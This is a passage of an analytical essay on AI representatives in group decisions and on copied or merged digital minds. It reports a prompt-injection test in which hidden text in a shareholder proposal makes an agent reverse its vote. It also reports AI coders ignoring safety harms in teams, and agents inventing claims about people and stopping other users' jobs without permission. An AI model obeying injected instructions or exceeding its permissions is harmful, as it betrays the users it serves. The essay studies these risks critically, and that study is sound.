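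List has single AI systems in mind, and a group of AI representatives would complicate the proposal. Even if every representative could tell right from wrong, the group might still adopt a decision that all of them had judged wrong, so the group itself would have to meet the conditions. It also matters who counts as the owner or operator. If each user is liable for their own representative, a user whom the group harms may have to pay part of their own compensation. It would make more sense to put the liability on whoever runs the group and wrote its procedure.

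### The Accountability Horizon

Transferring liability works only if someone can properly take it on. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim in *The Accountability Horizon* that in some mixtures of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet all four of their requirements for legitimacy.

- Attributability: only those who causally affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
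- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

The claim concerns loops of influence that contain both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who acts on an AI system's advice and whose response changes the system's next recommendation. Each AI agent has a score for executive autonomy (how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve) and another for epistemic autonomy (how much of what it believes can't be predicted from the supervisor's beliefs). Its compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 80 per cent on the first and 90 per cent on the second has a compound autonomy of 72 per cent.

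Suppose a loop contains one person and two such agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that none of them can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 28 per cent, because each must predict at least one agent that is 72 per cent unpredictable. The foreseeability rule therefore limits each one's share of the responsibility to 28 per cent. Together they can bear at most 84 per cent, and nobody outside the loop affected the outcome, so at least 16 per cent belongs to no one. In general, the shares can't reach 100 per cent if the lowest compound autonomy in a loop of *n* agents is above 1 − 1/*n*. This limit, the "Accountability Horizon", is 50 per cent for a loop of two, 67 per cent for three and 90 per cent for ten.

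By this measure, most of the paper's own examples are safe. An imagined hospital with three AI systems scores 17.5 per cent against a limit of 67. An imagined trading firm scores 62 per cent and crosses the limit only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy. A policy office in which officials review everything the AI produces has no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, but they say this confirms only that the model is consistent with itself.

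The gap in responsibility comes more from the foreseeability rule than from the loops or the AI. If a driver speeds through a village knowing there is a 10 per cent chance of killing someone, and does kill someone, the driver can bear at most 10 per cent of the responsibility under the rule. If nobody else contributed, the other 90 per cent belongs to no one. The requirements therefore fail even for one person acting alone, although Tibebu and Shemtaga say responsibility can always be allocated where there is no loop. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, because taking the risk was wrong.

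The argument for the 28 per cent limit also has a weak step, because an outcome can be easy to predict even when most of an agent's reasoning is hidden. If a trading system loses money on 95 days out of 100, a trader can foresee a loss without knowing the system's reasoning. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this ordinary probability of the outcome, but the limit used in the theorem leaves it out. The result therefore doesn't hold as generally as Tibebu and Shemtaga claim.

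The model also assumes a fixed pattern of influence and feedback that settles into a single stable result, but real firms reorganise and markets sometimes crash. Nor does the law always divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100 per cent, as the model does. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. By contrast, Tibebu and Shemtaga's shares can go to software, which has no money to pay a victim.

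They acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the collective as a whole to have caused the outcome. That is close to List's solution, so even if the theorem were sound, it would support holding the group responsible.

### AI teams that leave safety to one another

All these proposals concern what happens after a harm. A group can also cause harm because each member expects someone else to prevent it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams built from the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

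In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that could attract more views by promoting misinformation.

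Each team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who each did one part and couldn't message one another. With the model Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 14. How safely a model works alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how safely its teams will behave.

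To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When a coder did notice, it often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was on average 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

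This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility mattered on the sepsis task, but it doesn't prove that diffusion caused most of the gap, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. Sonnet 4.6 also had each program's score when it read the transcripts, although it had to support its findings with quotations. On the recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap.

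The researchers then tried changing the teams. The table shows the average gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

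The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, whoever had written it, so following instructions now meant testing and repairing the program. The other coders had kept to their own parts, as a well-behaved agent usually should. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, nor did having them review one another's work. On the recommender, the lead made little difference without the specification, which seems to have worked separately by making the coders more cautious.

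The agents in these teams represented nobody, and the people at risk were patients in a data set, so applying the result to a group of AI representatives is an extrapolation. Such a group could name one representative as lead, to find and stop decisions that would harm a user. In the workers' company, a lead could have asked whether C could afford the sacrifice before it took effect. But a lead with the power to overrule every other representative could also dominate them, so the users would need to be able to replace it. The lead would also have no money of its own, so a user it failed to protect would still need someone who had agreed to compensate them.

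## How faithfully AI representatives carry their users' views

To decide whether to keep or replace an AI representative, users need to be able to tell how well it speaks for them. Researchers have begun to measure this, since small groups of AI representatives now exist in experiments and on at least one public website.

### The same outcome as if the person had taken part

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a representative is faithful if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the person taking part. Outcomes are equivalent if they are worth the same to the participants on average. The formal measure is the largest gap in expected value that the substitution causes, across a chosen range of decision procedures. The paper argues that requiring a representative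 to say exactly what its user would have said asks too much in some ways and too little in others. It rules out differences that don't affect the decision, such as a blunter tone when the group's procedure ignores tone, but it doesn't account for how a small difference at one step can grow as the procedure continues.

By this definition, faithfulness depends on the procedure as well as the representative. Suppose a representative in the workers' company correctly reports that Worker A opposes the pay sacrifice, but wrongly reports that A thinks the danger is slight. If the company votes only on the sacrifice, the mistake doesn't affect the result. If it votes on the reasons, the mistake reverses the vote on danger and stops the sacrifice. The representative is then unfaithful, even though A gets the result A wanted.

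Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in group discussions, using records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, and the mediator revised it after the group members criticised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms in people's place, then had the mediator revise the first draft again. Models without this training made the final statement noticeably less valuable to the people they replaced, but trained models caused little or no loss, even when they replaced everyone in the group.

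This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models replaced people at only one step, after the mediator had read the people's own opinions. Another model, rather than the people themselves, estimated how much each person would agree with the result. When the researchers replaced only one person, the final statements were also fairly similar whichever model they used, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If so, the similarity is weak evidence that the models represented people faithfully. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulations and did not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

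### How Habermolt works

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where AI agents deliberate for real users. When they wrote, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. A view passes through several steps between the user and the collective statement.

1. Interview: the agent chats with its user and asks about their values.
2. Memory: the agent records whatever it thinks worth keeping in a document that it uses in every deliberation.
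3. Opinion: at intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those on which it thinks it knows enough, and writes a short opinion. The user can also pick a deliberation, in which case the agent first interviews them about that topic.
4. Candidate statements: agents can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement that the whole group might accept.
5. Ranking: each agent ranks the candidates on its user's behalf.
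6. Winner: the site combines the rankings by the Schulze method.
7. Edits: the user can change the memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the site then recalculates the winner.

The Schulze method can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose four agents rank three statements in the order a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by six votes to three, b beats c by seven to two, and c beats a by five to four. The method also counts indirect victories through a chain of statements, and scores each chain by the lowest number of winning votes at any step. The chain from a through b to c scores six, which is higher than the five votes c gets against a. Statement a also stays ahead of b, because a beats b with six votes and b's only chain back to a scores five. So a wins, although five of the nine agents prefer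 c to a.

Users don't have to be present for any of this. If someone proposes a new statement after an agent has ranked the others, the site puts it in the middle of that agent's ranking until the agent next reviews it. The winning statement can therefore depend partly on placements that neither the agent nor its user chose.

### When shared defaults look like agreement

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

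| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| On a user's own system outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", even though all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of its user. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like the other agents'. The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were no more varied.

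These figures don't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. Two texts can score as similar while taking opposite sides, and users who were interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Habermolt also requires every agent to state its position in the first sentence and not to hedge, which would make the openings more alike.

Studies that compare agents directly with people give stronger evidence. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked it to answer new questions as that person. Its accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 when it knew only 14 demographic facts about the person, 0.734 when it knew nothing about them, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between people's answers and those of their AI counterparts averaged only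 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the AI answers also varied less than the human ones on 154 of 164 measures.

A model that can't tell what its user thinks may give the answer it would give for anyone, which can make users seem to agree when they don't. Suppose 45 of 100 users support a proposal and 55 oppose it. If each representative has a 40 per cent chance of giving the model's default answer, and that answer is yes, the proposal will get 67 votes on average. Even a 10 per cent chance would give it a narrow majority on average. Adding more users and representatives would make the result more predictable but wouldn't remove the bias. The vote count alone couldn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't separate default yes votes from those that reflect a user's view.

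Agents may also agree too readily once they start talking. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget, so that more money for one purpose meant less for another.

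Discussion among agents may not have the same effect as discussion among people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used real survey records to build agents for members of a panel on whether a construction project should resume. At the start, 57 per cent of the real panel supported resuming it, but among the agents the share ranged from 29 to 89 per cent. After the simulated discussion, in all six models tested, most agents opposed resuming construction. The final shares were within 9 percentage points of those for agents that reasoned alone, so hearing from one another seems to have made little difference.

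### Agreeable statements and useful ones

Even if each agent reports its user's views accurately, the final statement may be too vague to use. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges scored the statements. For representativeness, they judged whether the statement fitted each agent's profile and opinion better than a plain summary written by one model did. For actionability, they scored the statement from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows three methods, with the GPT judge's score first and the Claude judge's second.

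| Method | Preferred to the plain summary | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary by one model | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's procedure | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two aims conflict. A statement that stays close to what everyone shares tends to be general, and one that names an institution or a deadline will lose some support. How much it loses depends on the judge. Under the GPT judge, the specific statement was far less representative than Habermolt's, but under the Claude judge it was only 6 percentage points behind and much more useful. Being specific may therefore make a statement only slightly less representative. Both judges compared the statements with what the agents had written, so a statement could score well without representing the users.

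A vague decision gives power to whoever carries it out. All three workers could accept "the company should take electrical safety seriously", but their manager could then cite it to support the pay sacrifice they all oppose.

### Whether users correct their representatives

Habermolt relies on users to catch their agents' mistakes. It emails them each week about the unreviewed action most likely to have misrepresented them, with a link to the page where they can change it. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one.

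The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked their agents. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, two of Habermolt's builders suggest that people don't bother to check an agent when nothing important depends on the result. Pettit argues that silence can count as endorsement only if members could object and know that they could. Habermolt's users could object easily, but many may not have known what their agents had written.

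The few corrections show the kinds of mistakes agents make. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added positions the agent had left out, and one complained that the text was too complicated to understand. The agents' rewrites didn't always help. One user objected to an argument for world government because Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point about history but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

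A successful correction can change the agent's memory and improve its future opinions, but it doesn't repair similar opinions the agent has already given elsewhere. The user has to find and edit those one by one, so the work grows as the agent gives more opinions. Habermolt also can't distinguish correcting a mistake from a change of mind, even though an opinion the user has since abandoned may have been accurate when the agent gave it.

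Paying more attention to an agent may not be enough to make it represent its user faithfully. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, helped 12 people in the UK design agents to represent them on household energy. The participants read their agents' descriptions, corrected them and tested the results. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately. The agents gave more similar answers than the people did, expressed stronger opinions, and never chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed something. One question was about slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the person was against the idea and the agent was for it.

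No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only their own agent. Some also came to prefer their agent's answer to their own, so a participant's agreement with their agent didn't always mean that the agent had been accurate. The sample is small, and people's views on unfamiliar subjects can change from one week to the next. But the study suggests that even careful users can't catch every kind of error on their own. Regularly asking a random sample of users and their agents the same questions, then comparing the answers, could reveal a shared bias.

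### How other people can steer a representative

An agent that understands its user can still be misled by what it reads. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes building an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 to advise him on shareholder votes. He told it his views on company governance, then gave it a difficult proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

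Hall then added a message to the proposal in characters invisible to people but readable by the agent. The message contained a false claim that major investors supported the proposal and an instruction to vote for it. The agent changed its recommendation to yes. Hall had designed a second agent to imitate a leading shareholder advisory firm. This agent was harder to mislead, but it reversed its advice on a Disney proposal after Hall added a visible section describing the subject as a priority for large investors.

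One person ran these tests on a few proposals, using models since replaced by newer ones, so the results don't show how often such attacks would work now. But they show that an agent can represent its user well until somebody has a reason to deceive it. The risk is greater when many representatives run on the same model, because one misleading document could change all their votes at once. Hall recommends treating such agents as advisers rather than letting them vote unsupervised, and warning users when small changes in a proposal's wording would reverse the advice.

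Users can also gain influence over one another by how they instruct their agents. Anthis and colleagues ran almost 6,000 simulated discussions in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. They measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget was to the one its simulated user wanted. Agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less than the others. Giving every user one agent therefore doesn't give them an equal say, and a user who can pay for a better model may have an advantage.

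### One agent for everyone or one each

If separate representatives are unreliable and unequal, a single agent that serves everybody might do better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings where users shared a scarce resource. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings, when the separate agents could message one another.

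| What users shared | What counted as success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of the changes completed, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

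In the fourth setting, users' agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met such requests about twice as often as the separate agents.

Some of the failures came from poor coordination. In the computing budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the meal and trip tasks, the agent placing the order had almost always received the request but often ordered before reading it. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, agents also invented claims about people.

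These results are good evidence about group outcomes but weaker evidence about what is good for each member. In the computing budget setting, the score was the total value of the completed work, and the researchers set each job's value according to how important its user had made it sound. A plan can maximise that total while giving some users nothing. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and attempts in which they did so usually scored higher. The meals and trips setting gives the best evidence that a single agent can also serve an individual member better, because its score depended on whether the group honoured one person's request.

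The single agent had an easier task than it would have in many real groups, because it received everyone's requests directly and nobody had told it to favour anyone. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test the case where a company with its own interests runs the single agent, which is where users would most need an agent on their side. Separate agents also did much better with better instructions. At the clinic, telling them to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised their success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84.

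People seem to like having their own representative. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. On average, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then decided alone. They rated being represented about as fair as taking part. But these ratings don't measure whether the process served people well, and most of Fell's participants were also pleased with agents that shared biases the participants couldn't see.

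### Whether the result is the judgment of a collective agent

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that when an AI system combines many people's opinions, the result isn't the judgment of a collective agent. They contrast this process with a citizens' assembly, whose members meet over weeks or months, come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they recommend. People who send their opinions to an AI system never form such a group. Revel and Pénigaud add that an agent must be able to give a coherent account of itself, so that others know what to expect and can hold it to what it has said. Language models can produce plausible reasons for almost anything, and they aren't liable for the results.

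The first argument requires more than Pettit's theory does, since Pettit counts even unwilling workers as members of their company. Habermolt fails the test of group agency for a different reason. It settles each deliberation separately, and Low and colleagues describe no step that checks the winning statements against each other. In that respect it resembles the Los Angeles electorate. Habermolt also doesn't act on its answers.

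A later system could be a group agent, even if its users never met, if it kept a record of its decisions, corrected contradictions and had money to spend on its goals. Jørgensen and colleagues' test could help show whether it behaved like one. The record would also partly address the second argument, because users could hold the system to its earlier decisions, whatever reasons a language model generated afterwards.

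Being a group agent wouldn't give such a system the right to bind its users. Revel and Pénigaud think AI-made judgments should inform public debate but never settle it, partly because nobody can check that a language model has given every person's contribution equal weight. In an ordinary election, people can see that each vote counts once. They can check Habermolt's final count in the same way, but they can't check the earlier step, in which a model turns a person's views into a ranking.

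Better accuracy wouldn't fully answer this objection. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that learning what someone would prefer is different from having a mandate to act for them. A representative could meet Jarrett and colleagues' standard perfectly, leading the group to the same outcome its user would have produced, even if the user never agreed to let it decide.

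## When members can be copied, edited or merged

An emulation could speak for itself, so it wouldn't need an AI representative. But emulations are still hypothetical, and so are complete mergers of human minds. The 2019 BrainNet experiment, which Zohny and Savulescu describe in *When Two Become One* (2024), linked three people's brains in a more limited way. Two people watched a game like Tetris while electrodes on their heads picked up whether they wanted to turn a falling block. Magnetic pulses passed their choices to the brain of a third person, who made the final decision without seeing the screen. Zohny and Savulescu think such devices are still far from producing a complete merger.

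The hypothetical cases matter because voting, leaving and suing all assume that a member is one continuing individual, whom nobody can copy, edit or merge with another. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn more generally that current human norms won't always suit digital minds. AI representatives already violate part of this assumption about members, since an operator can copy or alter them like any other software, but in their case the users' interests are the ones most clearly at stake.

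### Why competition might favour self-sacrifice

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues in six steps that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

1. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
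2. The employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest to free their computers.
3. Both methods work best with emulations that accept deletion, since others would try to escape. Some people might accept it. A soldier might die for a cause if other copies could carry on, and someone else might think that replacement by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening.
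4. Copies of one saved state start with the same loyalties. A group could test those loyalties in staged situations, and delete each copy before experience changed its values.
5. Employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running an emulation. Even a modest advantage would then let a superorganism outbid its rivals for computers, and emulations that wanted to survive as individuals couldn't afford to run.
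6. A country that banned all this would fall behind one that allowed it, and might have to drop the ban or face a stronger enemy.

To illustrate the last step, Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation killing 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who cared about their own survival would face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could soon replace its losses.

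As evidence that emulations might accept deletion, Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it asked about a replacement who carries on from where the person stopped. An emulation deleted after a day's work would lose that day's memories and any desires it had formed since morning.

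The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping values shared may take more resources than it is worth. In both evolution and human organisations, values are closely shared on small scales, such as within one animal's brain or one firm, but much less across a whole species or nation. Copies would adapt to their different jobs, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values could take a lot of resources. Deleting the copies would waste what they had learned, because there may be no easy way to combine many specialists' skills in one mind.

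Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would bring most of the same gains. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. Accepting such a deal peacefully requires much less of an emulation than devotion to a group does. He expects emulations' organisations to be somewhat larger than ours, perhaps with whole trades staffed by copies of one highly trained worker, but sees no reason to expect a single organisation that spans civilisation.

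This is a good reply to the claim about scale, because Shulman's argument needs copies to stay both loyal and useful, and the more they learn from their work, the less alike they will be. But it gives the copies little security, since a copy that runs out of money stops running in Hanson's world too. Property rights would at least protect it from theft and enslavement. The copy would remember agreeing to the terms, but after a year of its own life it might badly want to continue, and the original would lose nothing by enforcing them. Evidence about how quickly copies' values would diverge would largely settle the matter, but neither writer has any.

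### From linked brains to one mind

A superorganism still has separate members, however loyal they are, whereas a complete merger would leave one mind where there had been several. Sotala and Valpola (2012) explain in *Coalescing Minds* how this might happen, starting from an operation that does the reverse. When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, each half seems to have its own knowledge and preferences. In one well-known case, researchers questioned the two halves of a boy's brain separately about his future, and one half wanted to be a racing driver while the other wanted to be a draughtsman.

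Sotala and Valpola infer that enough connections between two people's brains would produce a single conscious mind with access to what both people know. They estimate this would take at least millions of connections. In a trial they cite, a patient used 96 electrodes to move a robotic hand by thought.

They think an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain, would offer a gentler route. The brain and the device would first have to learn each other's signals, which might take months or years. Memories would gradually spread into the device, much as the brain moves long-term memories from one region to another. As the brain aged, the device could take over more of its work, until the person lived entirely in the device. Two people could then link their devices if both used a standard interface. Unlike a direct link between brains, this might allow several streams of thought to run at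 once and share one store of memories.

The proposal assumes that most of the cortex handles information in the same basic way, so engineers would need to copy one method instead of hundreds. Sotala and Valpola support this with experiments that rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then learned to process images. But they admit that the rest of the brain would need replacing too. If emulations came first, linking them would be a programming problem. Connecting a neuron in Albert's emulated brain to one in Bob's might be no different from connecting two neurons in Albert's.

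Connecting two brains doesn't have to produce one person. Zohny and Savulescu discuss Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus. Each can report what the other's eyes see and feel a touch on the other's body. They are still two people, and Krista dislikes some foods that Tatiana eats.

Minds might want to merge so that they could trust each other completely. Members of an ordinary group may leave the work to others or break their promises, but a merged mind would have no separate members who could cheat each other. Sotala and Valpola imagine a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests merging with one devoted to Sweden's, since the merged mind could fairly easily serve both. Disagreement might still return if, for example, two minds that both wanted to promote communism merged, studied it further, and found that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

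### Votes for copies

Suppose a group has 100 members with one vote each, and one of them makes 150 copies of herself. If every copy gets a vote, she and her copies have 151 of the 250 votes. She would have needed only 99 copies for a majority. If changing the group's rules took 75 per cent of the votes, she could block any change with 33 copies and rewrite the rules alone with 296.

Copies might be common even if nobody was trying to win a vote. *Replication Ethics* (2017) predicts that copies of one person would be cheaper than emulations of many different people, because each different person would probably need a separate brain scan, while all the copies of one person would need only one.

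The group could limit the copies' votes in several ways.

| Rule | Votes for the member and her 150 copies | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a vote | 151 of 250 | The other 99 members |
| All copies of one person share a vote | 1 of 100 | Copies who have grown apart |
| Only biological people vote | None | Every emulation |
| Copies apply to join, as strangers would | 1 of 100 until the group admits some | Copies the group turns away |

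In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) shows why making copies share one vote could be cruel. His example is a being that is one individual on Monday, divides into a thousand on Tuesday, and recombines on Wednesday with all their memories. On Thursday it divides again, and this time 200 of the copies want to live separate lives. If each copy gets a full share of votes and public money, the being can divide to get more of both. If all the copies must split one share, the 200 will be poor and almost voteless unless they merge back, which might seem to them like dying.

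The rule that only biological people may vote resembles a proposal for today's internet. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that an online democracy must give each real person exactly one vote and shut out bots and fake identities. This would work well for AI representatives, since the group would count users and ignore how many agents each one ran. But it would fail emulations, because they might have interests of their own and nobody to vote for them.

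Treating copies as applicants seems the fairest of the four rules for a club or a firm, since a member of an ordinary club can't bring 150 friends to a meeting to vote. The rule would be harder to justify for a state, because copies it turned away might have nowhere else to go. All four rules require someone to decide what counts as one voter. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, notes that this may be unclear when several instances of the same program run in parallel.

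### Why copies make poor advisers

Even if the copies want only what is best for the group, their votes improve its decisions less than other members' votes would. If three independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority decision is right 78 per cent of the time. If the three are copies that always agree, the figure stays at 70 per cent, and adding more copies does not raise it.

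Copies can also make a good group worse. If one of the three independent voters adds two identical copies of herself, they have three of the five votes and decide everything. The group's accuracy then falls from 78 per cent to her own 70. Five independent voters would have been right 84 per cent of the time.

Real copies would drift apart as they gained different experience, which would restore some of the benefit. If three copies gave the same answer half the time and otherwise judged independently, they would be right about 74 per cent of the time. They would still share the original's blind spots, which cause the mistakes a group most needs someone else to catch. Shulman's superorganism would keep deleting copies to stop them drifting, which would make its members more loyal but their judgments less independent.

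### Refusing and leaving

An engineer has a near-veto if she is the only one who can restart a power station. She loses it if the company has a saved copy of her from when she was more cooperative, because the company can run the copy instead.

A group with a saved copy of an emulation could also repeat a request until the emulation agreed. Suppose it would agree one time in twenty, depending on how someone put the request. If the group could restart it from the same saved state and try a different approach each time, the emulation would remember only the current attempt. If each attempt also had the same independent chance of success, the group would have a 95 per cent chance of getting a yes within 60 attempts.

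Leaving fails in a similar way, because the group can restart a copy of the member who left. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded. It also suggests banning simulations of living people without their consent. The first rule would have to cover copies saved before the objection, or the group could restart an earlier one. It would also be hard to enforce against a group that kept its files secret, and the member who left would have no obvious way of finding out that a copy had been restarted.

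Copies could resist a group together much more easily than strangers could, because each would know roughly what the others wanted and how they would react. People planning a revolt usually have to find this out. But the same knowledge would help copies to dominate everyone else. Shulman describes a government that staffs its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal mind and regularly replaces them with fresh ones, so that no official works long enough to have second thoughts. It might have one copy to watch each resident. Such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

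### Editing members until they agree

Each of Pettit's three workers rejects only one of the reasons for the pay sacrifice. If they were emulations that the company could edit, changing one belief in each would make all three accept every reason and vote for the sacrifice. The company would then have a consistent set of views, and no worker would have anything to contest.

Editing members therefore defeats any safeguard that relies on what they say they want. A right that only a unanimous vote can override protects nobody if the group can edit its members to agree. Nor does a member's silence show endorsement if someone has removed the wish to object. *Futures with Digital Minds* mentions that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim experiences or rights, partly to avoid regulation and controversy.

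Members may also find it hard to notice that they are being edited. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a woman called Sarah, who exchanges signals with her partner through devices that read and stimulate their brains. Whenever she starts to question the relationship, her partner secretly uses the device to make her feel more attached and less willing to take risks. She assumes her feelings have changed naturally. Zohny and Savulescu suggest the law could require the devices' software to show each user how it is being used and to warn them of anything unauthorised. This might make control easier to prove than in an ordinary abusive relationship, where nobody records most of what happens. However, a skilled abuser could hack the software.

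Such a log would also be the most useful protection for emulations, so long as the group couldn't alter it. An emulation might want treatment for depression or a better memory, so banning all edits would go too far. A more workable rule would count an edited member's consent only if the member had agreed to the edit beforehand, knowing what it would do. Shulman expects that an emulation might willingly change its own copies. If A makes copies B and C and cares equally about both, A has a reason to make B and C care about each other. But A would be deciding what B and C want before either could object.

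### Who decides in a linked group

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) argues that linked minds could act as a group without knowing it. It describes an experiment in which three monkeys used brain implants to move a marker and earn a treat. Each monkey controlled two of the marker's three directions of movement, so none could do the task alone. They solved it together without being aware of one another.

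Most theories of joint action require the participants to intend to act together, and Pettit requires members at least to know they are helping to sustain a group. The monkeys meet neither requirement. Lyreskog and colleagues conclude that the theories need revising, but someone could equally conclude that the monkeys were parts of a machine rather than members of a group. Either description would be alarming for a human in the monkeys' position, because a person can't contest or leave a group without knowing it exists.

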